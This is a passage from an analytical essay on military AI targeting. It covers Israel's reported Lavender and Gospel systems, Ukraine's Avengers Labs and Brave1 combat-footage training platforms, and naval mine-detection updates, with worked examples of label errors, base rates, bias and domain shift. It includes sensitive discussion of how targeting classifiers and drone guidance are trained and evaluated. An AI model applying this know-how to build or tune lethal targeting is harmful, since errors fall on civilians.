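Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status they do not know, and the program estimates how closely each person resembles the confirmed cases. The military has not confirmed this description. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the confirmed militants are a random sample of all militants. If c is the share of militants whom intelligence has confirmed, then for a person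 with characteristics x

P(confirmed | x) = c × P(militant | x)

and dividing by c gives the probability that the person is a militant. This fails if some kinds of militant are easier to confirm than others. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The confirmed cases may therefore have included too many senior militants, while most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior ones.

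The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It says it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. In June 2024, it described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed there did not make anyone a lawful target (*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, 2026). Israel has also likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). The military says that an analyst must independently examine each target. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who has worked on targeting for the government, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the machine's recommendations (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless*, 2024).

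The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks them. Staff then set a threshold. He stressed that people make the final decisions. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) also reports that he disclosed that the military used an AI system in 2021 to identify leaders of Hamas missile units. Perhaps the military distinguishes between ranking suspects and identifying operatives, or uses the name "Lavender" only for the database. The lecture does not show how carefully analysts checked the results in the war that began in October 2023.

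The main claims in the +972 investigation do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A tool ranked people by their likeness to known militants | An Israeli officer's recorded lecture and anonymous officers |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers |
| The training data included civil-defence workers | One anonymous source who worked with the team that trained Lavender |
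| Lavender was right about 90% of a checked sample | Anonymous officers |
| Officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Two anonymous officers |

In 2026, the documentary *NAZA* added testimony from 24 anonymous insiders. According to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), they also described AI systems that identified large numbers of low-ranking suspects. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, co-directed the film, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

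### What the 10% error rate measured

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly, and the army then approved its widespread use. Nobody has independently audited the result.

Since the sample contained only people Lavender had selected, the 90% is the program's precision and does not measure how many militants it missed. If the sample had 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, so sample size was not the main problem.

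The staff's definition of a correct identification matters more. +972 Magazine describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere says the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. Suppose 90 of 100 people in the sample had some affiliation with Hamas, but 15 of those 90 were police officers or rescue workers. The reported error rate would be 10%, although 25 of the 100 were not fighters.

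The threshold also changed after the check. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that with a broader definition of an operative the machine began to flag civil-defence personnel and police officers. Suppose the original list had 20,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 more, 30% of them wrong. The full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%. Militants are also a small part of the population, so the base-rate effect from the Patriot case applies. Wrongly marking fewer than two in every thousand civilians would be enough to put 3,700 errors on a list of 37,000 names.

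The officers said that the only check on junior suspects before an attack was whether the target was a man, which took B. about 20 seconds. Because the military wings have no women, this check could catch women marked by mistake, but not civilian men. If Lavender was equally likely to mark civilian men and women by mistake, five women among 100 names would suggest that about five of the men were mistakes too. The number of men would probably be higher, since civilian men may resemble militants more closely than civilian women do in their contacts and movements.

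Wrong labels explain only part of the harm to civilians. The officers described attacks on suspects in their homes at night, with their families present, and a perfect classifier would not have protected the families. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the machines were dangerous because they supplied enough targets for mass bombardment, not simply because they make mistakes. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. This total includes targets of every kind, so it does not show how many came from AI.

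### Why more data cannot repair a wrong label

The source who worked with the training team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, to include civil-defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made Lavender more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of communication.

Random labelling mistakes do less damage. Suppose that staff accidentally reverse each label with probability ρ. With enough data, the classifier learns

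P(labelled militant | x) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × P(militant | x)

If ρ is 10%, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.26. The scores move towards 0.5 without crossing it, and the ranking of people does not change. More examples help because the random mistakes average out.

A wrong definition of a militant leads to errors about the same kind of person every time. Suppose that 1,000 rescue workers and 20 militants share a pattern of calls at all hours, trips to bombed sites and contact with Hamas officials. Someone with this pattern has about a 2% chance of being a militant. If rescue workers are labelled as militants, the figure in the training data would be 100%, and ten times as much data would only make the classifier more certain. In a test set labelled the same way, every rescue worker on the list would count as a correct identification.

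Adding new kinds of data does not solve this either. Photographs of uniforms might allow a program to tell rescuers from fighters, but training won't teach it the difference if both have the same label. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) disputes the broader assumption that more personal data brings more accuracy, because large datasets often reproduce noise, bias and contextual errors. It adds that more data can greatly increase the number of targets, and cites the Lavender investigation. That example supports the claim less than it appears to, because B. attributed the changing numbers to the threshold and the definition of an operative.

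More data could correct some of Lavender's other reported errors. The program sometimes marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. In these cases the militant's label may have been right, but the program attached his data to somebody else. A recent recording of the phone's user might have revealed the mistake.

War can also make a useful clue nearly worthless. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of militants and 3% of civilians change phones within a few months. A phone change then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. If bombing and displacement raise these rates to 60% and 50%, a phone change multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A classifier trained on peacetime data would still use the factor of ten. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war.

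### Why people are harder to label than tanks

Analysts will usually agree on whether a clear photograph shows a tank, but membership of an armed group may have no visible sign. One officer asked whether someone counts as an operative if they receive no salary from Hamas but help it in various ways, or if they have left it. Different answers would give many people different labels, even if the data about them stayed the same.

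A clerk or rescue worker in a Hamas-run administration can be a civilian, and international humanitarian law specifically protects civil-defence workers. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing a mortar counts as direct participation, selling food to the mortar's crew generally does not, and lawyers disagree about cases in between. A label for direct participation therefore needs to include when the person took part. If a man took part on Monday and the dataset omits the date, a classifier may still treat him as a target on Thursday, when he could be a protected civilian.

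These judgements depend on what people do and why, and surveillance data give only indirect evidence of either. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns against substituting statistical inference for the qualitative judgements the law requires. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, though it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

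Even after an attack, it may be impossible to check whether the target was labelled correctly. Investigators can inspect a burnt-out vehicle to identify it, but they can seldom tell from a man's remains whether he belonged to an armed group. An accuracy figure for a system like Lavender therefore mostly measures how often it agrees with analysts, who may be wrong themselves.

### The rejected targets that nobody kept

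The Gospel raises the separate problem of missing examples. The NZ Herald describes it as machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. It searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, then proposes the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each proposal before a senior officer adds it to a target bank. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, quotes Mimran's estimate that the Gospel and related systems can suggest about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, while 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 in 300 days.

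*Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), reports that the Israeli military lacked data to teach its algorithms "what is not a target" because it had not kept records of the possible targets that analysts examined and rejected. JINSA promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel and mostly praises the technology, so it had little reason to invent a flaw. The passage on rejected targets does not name the Gospel, but Brumfiel, who interviewed JINSA's Blaise Misztal, connects the two. Misztal hoped that the military had fixed the problem by 2023, but there seems to be no public evidence either way.

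If a training set contains nothing but targets, a program that calls every building a target makes no errors on it. Developers can avoid this by having the program flag only buildings that closely resemble known targets, or by adding random buildings to the training set and assuming they are harmless. Neither method gives the program the most informative negative examples, which are buildings that looked suspicious enough to investigate but turned out to be harmless. A new well on a farm, for instance, might look like a tunnel shaft from above.

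In an invented example, a program gives each building a suspicion score. Ordinary buildings average 2, buildings that analysts investigated and rejected average 6, and real targets average 8. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If developers train the program on equal numbers of targets and ordinary buildings, the cutoff that produces the fewest errors is 5, halfway between the two averages. If they use rejected buildings instead of ordinary ones, the cutoff rises to 7.

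| Type of building | Marked as targets with boundary at 5 | Marked as targets with boundary at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | almost none |
| Investigated and rejected | 84% | 16% |
| Real target | 99.9% | 84% |

With the boundary at 5, the program would score 99.9% on a test of targets and ordinary buildings. It would also mark as targets 84% of the buildings that analysts would reject. Moving the boundary to 7 would prevent most of these false alarms, but the program would then miss 16% of the real targets. Other data might better separate real targets from rejected buildings, but developers need examples of rejected buildings to find out which data would do so.

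Keeping the rejected targets is an easy remedy, provided that the military also records why it rejected them. A lawyer might turn down an attack on a rocket store because it would kill too many civilians. If developers labelled the store "not a target", the program would learn that rocket stores are harmless. The remedy also depends on analysts being willing to reject targets. Mimran told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure are more likely to accept the machine's recommendations, right or wrong. They would then produce few negative examples, and the targets they approved by mistake could enter the training data as positive ones.

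### Which people a system may misclassify

In a 2024 SIPRI background paper on bias in military AI, Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between bias in society, bias in data processing and algorithm development, and bias in use. They also refer to the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. If analysts label men partly on that basis, a classifier can learn to use age, sex and location as shortcuts, and most of the people it wrongly flags will be young civilian men. The check on Lavender's targets could not correct this, because a suspect only had to be male to pass it.

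SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) examines the legal consequences of such bias. Bruun and Bo (*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, 2025) argue that bias can affect how the rules of proportionality and precautions are applied, as well as the rule of distinction, often in subtler ways than policy debates suggest. For instance, a program that counts every man in a building as a fighter would underestimate how many civilians an attack might kill, even if the intended target was a militant.

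Disability can change what a sensor records. Privacy International points out that even advanced militaries struggle to tell a walking cane from a gun or to recognise that an assistive device is harmless. A detector trained on data that includes few people who use canes or wheelchairs would have little chance to learn the difference.

Privacy International also warns of bias against racialised groups, which uneven surveillance could cause. If an army watches one ethnic group more closely, it will probably confirm more militants in that group, and a classifier may then treat the group's dialect or neighbourhoods as signs of militancy. Local customs can also mislead a system. The reported confusion over names, nicknames and shared phones in Gaza depends partly on how families choose names and use phones. A detector trained elsewhere might classify farmers as fighters in a region where they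 carry rifles to protect their animals.

Anonymous officers described the mistakes over names and phones and the check on sex, but nobody appears to have published Lavender's or the Gospel's error rates by sex, age, ethnicity or disability. The effects on particular groups are therefore plausible but not demonstrated. To measure them, the military would need a separate false-alarm rate for each group, as the detector in the snow example needed one for each kind of terrain. If rescue workers are 1% of civilians, and a program wrongly marks 10% of them but only 0.1% of other civilians, the overall false-alarm rate is only about 0.2%, yet rescue workers make up about half of the civilians on the list.

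### Are people any less biased?

B. defended the reliance on Lavender by saying that he trusted "a statistical mechanism" far more than a soldier still grieving for a friend killed two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger can distort judgement, and a program applies the same rule to each person whatever happened that week. A fair test would give the same suspects to the program and to analysts with a realistic amount of time, then count the false positives and false negatives of each. No such test seems to be public. Israel's earlier procedure is a poor baseline, because analysts used it to examine a few dozen senior operatives in detail.

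Lavender's scores still depended on people who had lost friends or were under pressure. By the officers' accounts, people chose the training examples, defined what counted as an operative and lowered the threshold while superiors shouted for more targets. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025) responds to the argument about human bias by saying that AI amplifies that bias as well as replicating it. This is at least plausible for a wrong label, because a prejudiced analyst affects only some of the cases and a colleague may disagree. If two analysts each overlook 20% of the wrongly marked people, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, whereas running the same program a second time removes none of them.

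One advantage of a program over an analyst is that developers can change its labels and run it again. If the Israeli military has kept Lavender's training data, it could relabel the civil-defence workers as civilians, retrain the program and count how many of the 37,000 people would no longer be on the list.

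## Ukraine's combat footage as training data

Ukraine advertises its training data and invites allies to train on it, whereas Israel keeps Lavender's secret. Ukrainian drones film tanks, guns, soldiers and incoming drones every day, so developers there need not rely on simulators or peacetime exercises for images of enemy equipment. According to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in March 2026 that the collection held millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and called it "unmatched anywhere else in the world".

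### DELTA, Avengers Labs and the Brave1 Dataroom

News reports sometimes confuse DELTA with Avengers Labs. DELTA is the battle-management system that Ukrainian forces use during the fighting, and it receives drone video. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train their own models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* puts the platform's dataset at 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA.

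Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, built a separate platform for aerial targets, the Brave1 Dataroom, with the American company Palantir. In January, Gosselin-Malo reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) that the platform's first purpose was to help interceptor drones find Shahed-type drones, which Russia launches in large numbers for long-range attacks. Only Ukrainian companies could use it then, and they had to pass a security check, according to C-UAS Hub. By June, more than 100 companies had access, according to Censor.net's *Development of interceptor drones* (2026).

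| | DELTA | Avengers Labs | Brave1 Dataroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managing the battle | Training models for drones and other uncrewed systems | Training models, mainly for interceptor drones |
| Data | Drone video and records of targets | Over 5 million annotated frames of ground and aerial targets | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets |
| Users | Ukrainian forces | Over 30 Ukrainian companies; Britain and Denmark as partners | Over 100 Ukrainian companies |

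### From video to labelled frames

A typical video camera records about 30 pictures, or frames, a second. People turn frames into training examples by selecting some, drawing a box around each object and adding a label such as "tank". Software can suggest boxes and labels for people to correct. A detector then learns to reproduce the boxes and labels.

The value of 5 million frames depends on how the annotators selected them. The frames would cover only 46 hours of video if the annotators took every one, but almost 14,000 hours if they took one every ten seconds. Украина.ру's *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026) raises this objection and argues that a model trained on nearly identical neighbouring frames would fail at the slightest change of light. The objection is sound, although the outlet belongs to the Russian state and has every reason to belittle the project. The article also gives 46 hours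 as the length of 6 million frames, which would last almost 56.

Fedorov's number of flights allows a rough estimate. If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied 100 frames on average. Statisticians correct for similar observations with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number per flight and ρ the similarity of frames from the same flight, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.9, the 5 million frames are worth about 55,000 unrelated ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 99,000. The formula was made for estimating averages, so it is only a loose guide to the value of training data. Even the lower figure is far above the 360 real photographs that TNO used for its best vehicle detector.

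Similar frames can inflate a test score if some are in the training set and others in the test set, as with the near-duplicate radar images in ATRNet-STAR. Developers can prevent this by assigning whole flights to one set or the other. To estimate how a detector will do next month, they should test it on flights later than any in the training set.

Labels are much scarcer than video. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (2026) describes a separate archive at Enabled Intelligence, an American labelling company. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours would contain 54 billion frames, more than 10,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has annotated.

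Украина.ру points out that if annotators consistently mislabel camouflaged vehicles or decoys in a shared dataset, every company that trains on it will inherit the error. A military that compared two of these companies' detectors might then mistake their agreement for evidence that both are correct.

### Training without seeing the images

Ukrainian companies that want to use Avengers Labs sign a licence with the ministry. They must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, own no business there, be free of sanctions and stay out of the occupied territories. According to УНІАН's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times report, access is free but companies must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian military. The platform runs on a cloud service outside Ukraine.

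Britain signed an agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026 on access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs AI platform, and the two governments announced the terms on 25 September. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that the British defence ministry will select up to 12 companies, which can start only after they clear Ukrainian export control. Their first task will be to develop models for drones with poor links to their operators or to satellite navigation. The selection began with the September announcement, and officials expected it to take several weeks, so British companies had not yet started training models on the platform.

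British ministers called the opening of Ukraine's AI training platform to UK companies a world first. Ukraine had already shared combat training data with allies, but access to the platform itself was new, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Denmark followed on 18 November, according to *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

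The partners cannot download the frames. Instead, a company trains its model on the platform and obtains the trained weights. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays their release, because footage can reveal where units are and how they move. Danish developers may use their results in their own defence projects, so the ban on downloads evidently does not keep all the benefits inside Ukraine. Ukraina.ru argues that a partner who has the weights hardly needs the frames.

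The restriction makes errors harder to diagnose. Украина.ру gives the example of a model confusing a wooden dummy with a self-propelled gun. An engineer would normally look through the images that caused the mistake, which takes longer in a closed system. Unless the platform provides the tools, Avengers Labs users can't black out parts of an image to look for shortcuts, as researchers did with MSTAR. They would also need to know how many frames show snow, smoke or a particular type of camera, and anonymisation could remove some of this information along with the locations.

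### Guidance in the last stretch of flight

The ministry describes two common uses of models trained on its data. In the first, an operator chooses a target and the drone steers itself through the final part of its flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link between operator and drone, and a drone that depends on its operator will then probably miss. With onboard guidance, the operator marks an object in the video, and the software finds it in each new frame and keeps the drone heading towards it.

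A human has selected the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon system as defined here. The software only has to keep tracking the object through smoke, behind branches and past similar vehicles, which footage of real attacks should help it learn to do. It does not have to recognise the object as a tank. The farther the weapon has to travel, the more likely the software is to lose the target. If it had a 2% chance each second of losing the object or jumping to another one, it would keep tracking the target through a 5-second approach 90% of the time, but through a 20-second approach only 67% of the time.

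The second use does involve an autonomous weapon system. The drone flies to an area, finds a target by itself and acts on the "mission logic". According to УНІАН, when a developer trains a model on the platform's "tanks" category, "tanks" becomes an option on the drone's menu, and a soldier selects it before launch. The annotators' definition of a tank then becomes part of the order to attack. This may be acceptable for tanks, but the platform also has footage of lorries at night. The shape of a lorry is not enough to tell whether it carries shells or flour, so a soldier who selected "lorries" would be relying on there being no civilian lorries in the area.

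Most drones with such software still need a human to confirm the target, although УНІАН reports that both Russia and Ukraine have used a few fully autonomous attack drones. A Russian one killed three people in a town in southern Ukraine in July, according to Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*. It is unclear what that drone's software was looking for, so the deaths cannot be traced to its training data. Three products developed on Avengers Labs were being used at the front by September. Fedorov, who has since left office, has started an investment fund that aims to field fully autonomous weapons in 2027.

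### What the 70% and 5% figures measure

The ministry says that a detection system trained on the Avengers dataset finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The system runs inside DELTA, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and shows its detections to people. The 70% is a detection rate, not a hit rate, and the announcement does not include the test method or the number of false alarms.

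The phrase "all enemy targets" is also hard to interpret, because somebody has to find the targets before anyone can count the ones the software missed. Suppose a set of videos contains 1,000 targets, annotators find 800 of them, and the software detects 560 of those. Its measured detection rate is 70%. Its true rate is 56% if it finds none of the other 200 and 76% if it finds them all. The lower figure seems more likely, since a target that a careful annotator misses will usually be hard for software to detect too.

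An executive at a company that uses the platform gave the New York Times a second figure, a false-alarm rate below 5% during training. This could mean fewer than 5% of the detections were wrong, which would be impressive if it held up in combat. It could also mean the model raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of the frames with no target. At a 5% rate, a drone that searched empty fields for ten minutes would raise alarms in 900 of its 18,000 frames. Under УНІАН's wording, missed targets might also count as false alarms. Training statistics are also weak evidence of how the model performs on new footage, unless the developers set aside separate flights for testing.

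Other official figures are totals. In a headline, the ministry reports more than 6,600 targets hit a day, as recorded in DELTA, and Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* cites an older claim that AI tools helped spot 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Neither total gives a success rate without the number of attempts or missed targets.

Even a reliable hit rate would not isolate the effect of the training data. A simplified formula is

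P(hit) = P(drone reaches the target area) × P(guidance holds until impact)

In a hypothetical example, 70% of drones reach the target area. Under jamming, a manually guided drone then has a 30% chance of completing its approach. Software trained on combat footage raises this to 80%, which increases the overall hit rate from 21% to 56%. If the same software trained on ordinary traffic videos would complete 75% of approaches, the hit rate would be 52.5%. The combat footage would then account for 3.5 of the 35 percentage points gained, and the rest would come from no longer needing the radio link. To measure the footage's contribution, testers would have to fly identical drones against the same kinds of targets, using two versions of the software trained on different data.

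### What the drones filmed and what they missed

The footage covers many conditions that are hard to simulate. It shows real smoke and burnt-out vehicles, along with the effects of shaking lenses, compression and interference. The platform has categories for tanks in winter. The British government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) mentions thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. UNITED24 Media describes clips of a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. Training on such footage would probably have prepared DARPA's detector better for the Marines who evaded it.

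The dataset can represent only what drones managed to film. They seldom fly in severe wind or ice, and a drone that loses its video link sends back nothing more. Hidden vehicles are less likely to appear in the data because drone crews find fewer of them. If r is the chance that drones film a vehicle, the share of hidden vehicles in the footage is

share in footage = h × r_hidden / (h × r_hidden + (1 − h) × r_open)

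where h is their true share. Suppose that 40% of vehicles are hidden, and that drones film 10% of those and 80% of the vehicles in the open. Hidden vehicles would make up less than 8% of the footage. A detector that found 75% of open vehicles and 15% of hidden ones would then score about 70% on this footage but find only 51% of the vehicles actually there. More flights of the same kind would not correct the proportions. Developers would need footage of places where other evidence, such as intercepted radio traffic, had revealed a vehicle that the drones had overlooked.

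The shortage of civilians in the data is a more serious gap. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets as target types. Civilian cars and people may still appear in the frames, and a detector learns to treat anything the annotators left unboxed as background, so such frames teach it what not to attack. But most civilians have left the areas closest to the front. If 98% of the people in the footage are soldiers, a model that labels every person "infantry" will be right 98% of the time on a test set from the same flights, but only 2% of the time in a town where 2% of people are soldiers. An infantry detector needs footage of farmers, medics and refugees taken from the same height with the same cameras, which is the equivalent of the records of rejected targets that the Gospel's developers lacked.

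The labels also have to distinguish Russian equipment from Ukrainian, although both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed models. LB.ua's list specifies Russian tanks. An annotator may know from the location that a T-72 is Russian, but a detector on a drone has only the image. It may learn to rely on painted markings, which crews can change, or it may detect every T-72, in which case the soldier has to choose an area without friendly ones.

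### Decoys, metal sheds and old frames

Russian forces have a strong incentive to make the dataset obsolete. Since 2024 some of their crews have welded large metal sheds over tanks to protect them from drones. A shed makes a tank look more like a barn but doesn't change its correct label, which is an example of covariate shift. A good decoy causes the opposite problem, because it looks like the tanks in the training set but its correct label is "not a target". Camouflage removes the outlines and heat patterns that a detector has learned to use. УНІАН quotes an expert who says that Russia has found a way to fool Ukrainian AI drones, but that it may work only for a while because the systems learn.

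For a model to learn about new sheds or decoys, annotators have to find and label frames of them, and developers then have to retrain the model, test it and install it on the drones. This is a supervised update, unlike the in-operation learning that the next section examines. Combat video helps because a close-up from an attacking drone may reveal that a tank is made of plywood, and annotators can then correct the labels on earlier footage of it.

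A few thousand new frames can have little effect among millions of old ones. Developers can give recent frames more weight, for example

w = 2^(−age / h)

so that a frame loses half its weight every h months. If h is two months, footage from ten months ago counts for only 1/32 as much as today's. That would be sensible for decoys, but it would also discard most of last winter's snow just before the next winter. Weather comes back each year, while an abandoned type of camouflage may not, so a single half-life for the whole dataset is a poor choice.

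The table shows how the age of the newest footage could affect the share of vehicles a detector finds. In this hypothetical example, the detector finds 70% of familiar-looking vehicles and 30% of altered ones, and another 10% of all vehicles are altered each month.

| Age of the newest footage | Vehicles altered since then | Vehicles detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0% | 70% |
| 1 month | 10% | 66% |
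| 3 months | 30% | 58% |
| 6 months | 60% | 46% |

Ukraine's delay in releasing data makes the data older still, though the announcements do not give the length of the delay. A short delay may be worthwhile, because a unit's position can change within days, whereas a new kind of shed takes longer to spread. Waiting two weeks could remove much of the danger to soldiers and lower detection by about two percentage points in this example. Waiting six months would protect soldiers only slightly better and lower detection far more.

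Labelling, training, testing and installation add to the delay. The ministry says it continuously adds to the dataset, but this does not show how often companies update the models on their drones. C-UAS Hub reports that drone designs in the war evolve every six weeks. That rate applies more to aerial targets than to tanks, and a 90-day development cycle like Maven's would span two such changes. Украина.ру contrasts weekly revisions at the front with NATO certification that lasts months or years. It expects the battlefield to have changed by the time a foreign contractor has trained its model, but offers no test results to support this. The British procedure, a competition followed by export control, does suggest that foreign companies will work more slowly than Ukrainian ones.

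УНІАН reports that Russia also collects battlefield data for AI, but it is not known how Russia handles the data or whether it shares them with Iran, China or North Korea. Comparing Russian and Ukrainian detectors would require error rates for both.

### Would the data help in another war?

In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that Kyiv is turning battlefield data into strategic leverage. Britain's offer of research help and the number of companies that have signed up support this claim. They show that governments and companies expect the data to be useful, but not that a model trained on the data will work elsewhere.

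A standard result in learning theory helps to separate the issues. For a classifier h with two categories, trained in one place and used in another,

error_new(h) ≤ error_Ukraine(h) + d + λ

Here d measures how different the inputs from the two places are for this type of classifier, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both places. If the three terms were 5%, 30% and 2%, the error in the new war could be as high as 37%. If twice as much Ukrainian footage halved the first term, the limit would fall only to 34.5%. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, but it explains why the size of the dataset is a weak argument for its value in other wars. The λ term becomes large when the same image needs different labels, as when a T-72 belongs to the enemy in one war and to an ally in the next.

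For Britain and Denmark, d may be fairly small because they mainly prepare to fight Russia. The vehicles would be similar, and the fields and forests might be too, at least in parts of eastern Europe. d may also be small for Shahed-type drones. Iran uses them as well, and Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries in March 2026. A drone against the sky has a simpler background than a tank in a village, though hot desert air could change its thermal image.

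A war in the Pacific would differ much more, with Chinese ships and vehicles, islands and open sea. Models trained on Ukrainian footage might fail there, as radar classifiers did in new scenes on ATRNet-STAR, although radar images differ from video. Украина.ру identifies a similar risk within a single war, where a model trained on shaky, compressed video from cheap cameras may lose accuracy on expensive NATO optics. The model may also be too large for the chip on a small drone, and compressing it to fit can reduce accuracy further.

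One British pilot project already uses Ukrainian data in a very different setting. It uses buried fibre-optic cables as a sensor meant to protect a defence site from "protestors and hostile actors". The system only raises an alarm, so its mistakes are less dangerous than a weapon's. But protesters at a British base probably move differently from soldiers near a trench, and the soil is different too. The project could provide useful evidence if the government published how many intruders the sensor missed and how often it mistook deer or dog walkers for intruders.

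The best argument for transfer is that a model can be adapted to a new war. Just as 30 real photographs greatly improved TNO's detector, a small collection from the new war might be enough to adapt a model trained on Ukrainian video, because the model would already have learned about smoke, motion blur and partly hidden vehicles. An ally with such a model could adapt faster than a country that started from nothing. Developers could test this by training two copies of a detector, one with the Ukrainian footage and one with ordinary public images, adding the same 30 or 300 local images to each, and comparing their missed targets and false alarms on video from the new place.

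This head start would not include knowledge of the civilians there. Tiền Phong's *Ukraine mở kho hơn 5 triệu video chiến trường* reports that the licence has no separate human-rights clause and that Ukrainian officials hold each recipient state responsible for complying with treaties. The recipient would therefore have to collect footage of local buses, tractors and crowds before it could estimate the false-alarm rate.

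The advantage also shrinks as more countries gain access to the footage. Russia may have its own footage suited to a war with NATO. Ukraine has fought with Leopard and Abrams tanks, so Russia has had years to film Western equipment from drones in mud, snow and smoke.

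## Systems that learn during operations

Russian crews can change the look of their tanks before Ukrainian developers have labelled enough images to retrain a detector. A weapon that learned the new look from its own camera would avoid this delay, but it would change what it treats as a target without anyone checking the result. Journalists and manufacturers often say that a system "learns" without making clear whether it learns during operation or people retrain it.

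### Who changes the software, and when?

The simplest arrangement is to collect data now and use them later. In January 2020, staff from the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University recorded data at Fort Hunter Liggett, an Army base, for training a system that recognises objects in the field (Ferraris, 2020, *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield*). Recording the data did not change the system.

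In a supervised update, such as Maven's retraining after a change in the weather, people label the new data and test the retrained version before anyone uses it. A system that learns during operations updates itself without this human labelling and testing. For example, it might treat every object it confidently classifies as a tank as a new training example, and adjust its weights before the next flight or even during the current one.

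Public accounts of Maven, Lavender and Ukraine's drones describe people choosing the training data and developers training the software. None describes a fielded weapon that changes its own target recognition during use. Such a weapon may still exist, because militaries publish little about how their software changes. Anyone who claims that a weapon is self-learning should at least state what changes the model's weights and whether anyone tests the updated model before the next attack.

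Loose wording can make a supervised update sound like learning during operations. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*, a contract would allow minesweeping drones "to update their detection algorithms in days instead of months". The underlying Reuters report, published as Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), describes the Navy finding failures and pushing corrections to the drones. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy officer on the project, spoke of updating the vehicles' software "based on what they just learned", but he meant updates that people made after the vehicles had come back. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, uses the word "adaptive", which could refer to either supervised updates or learning during operations.

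### Project AMMO

The contract is part of Project AMMO, which the Navy began in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar, and software distinguishes explosives from objects such as fish traps. Sailors review the images, so AMMO is a decision-support system. In a separate competition, the DIU is looking for uncrewed systems that can complete the whole "detect-to-engage kill chain" against mines.

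Mine detectors need frequent updates because the seabed varies. According to Bloomberg, DIU officials said that identifying objects on sand differs from identifying them on rock or among debris, and that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. An enemy can also lay a type of mine that is missing from the training data.

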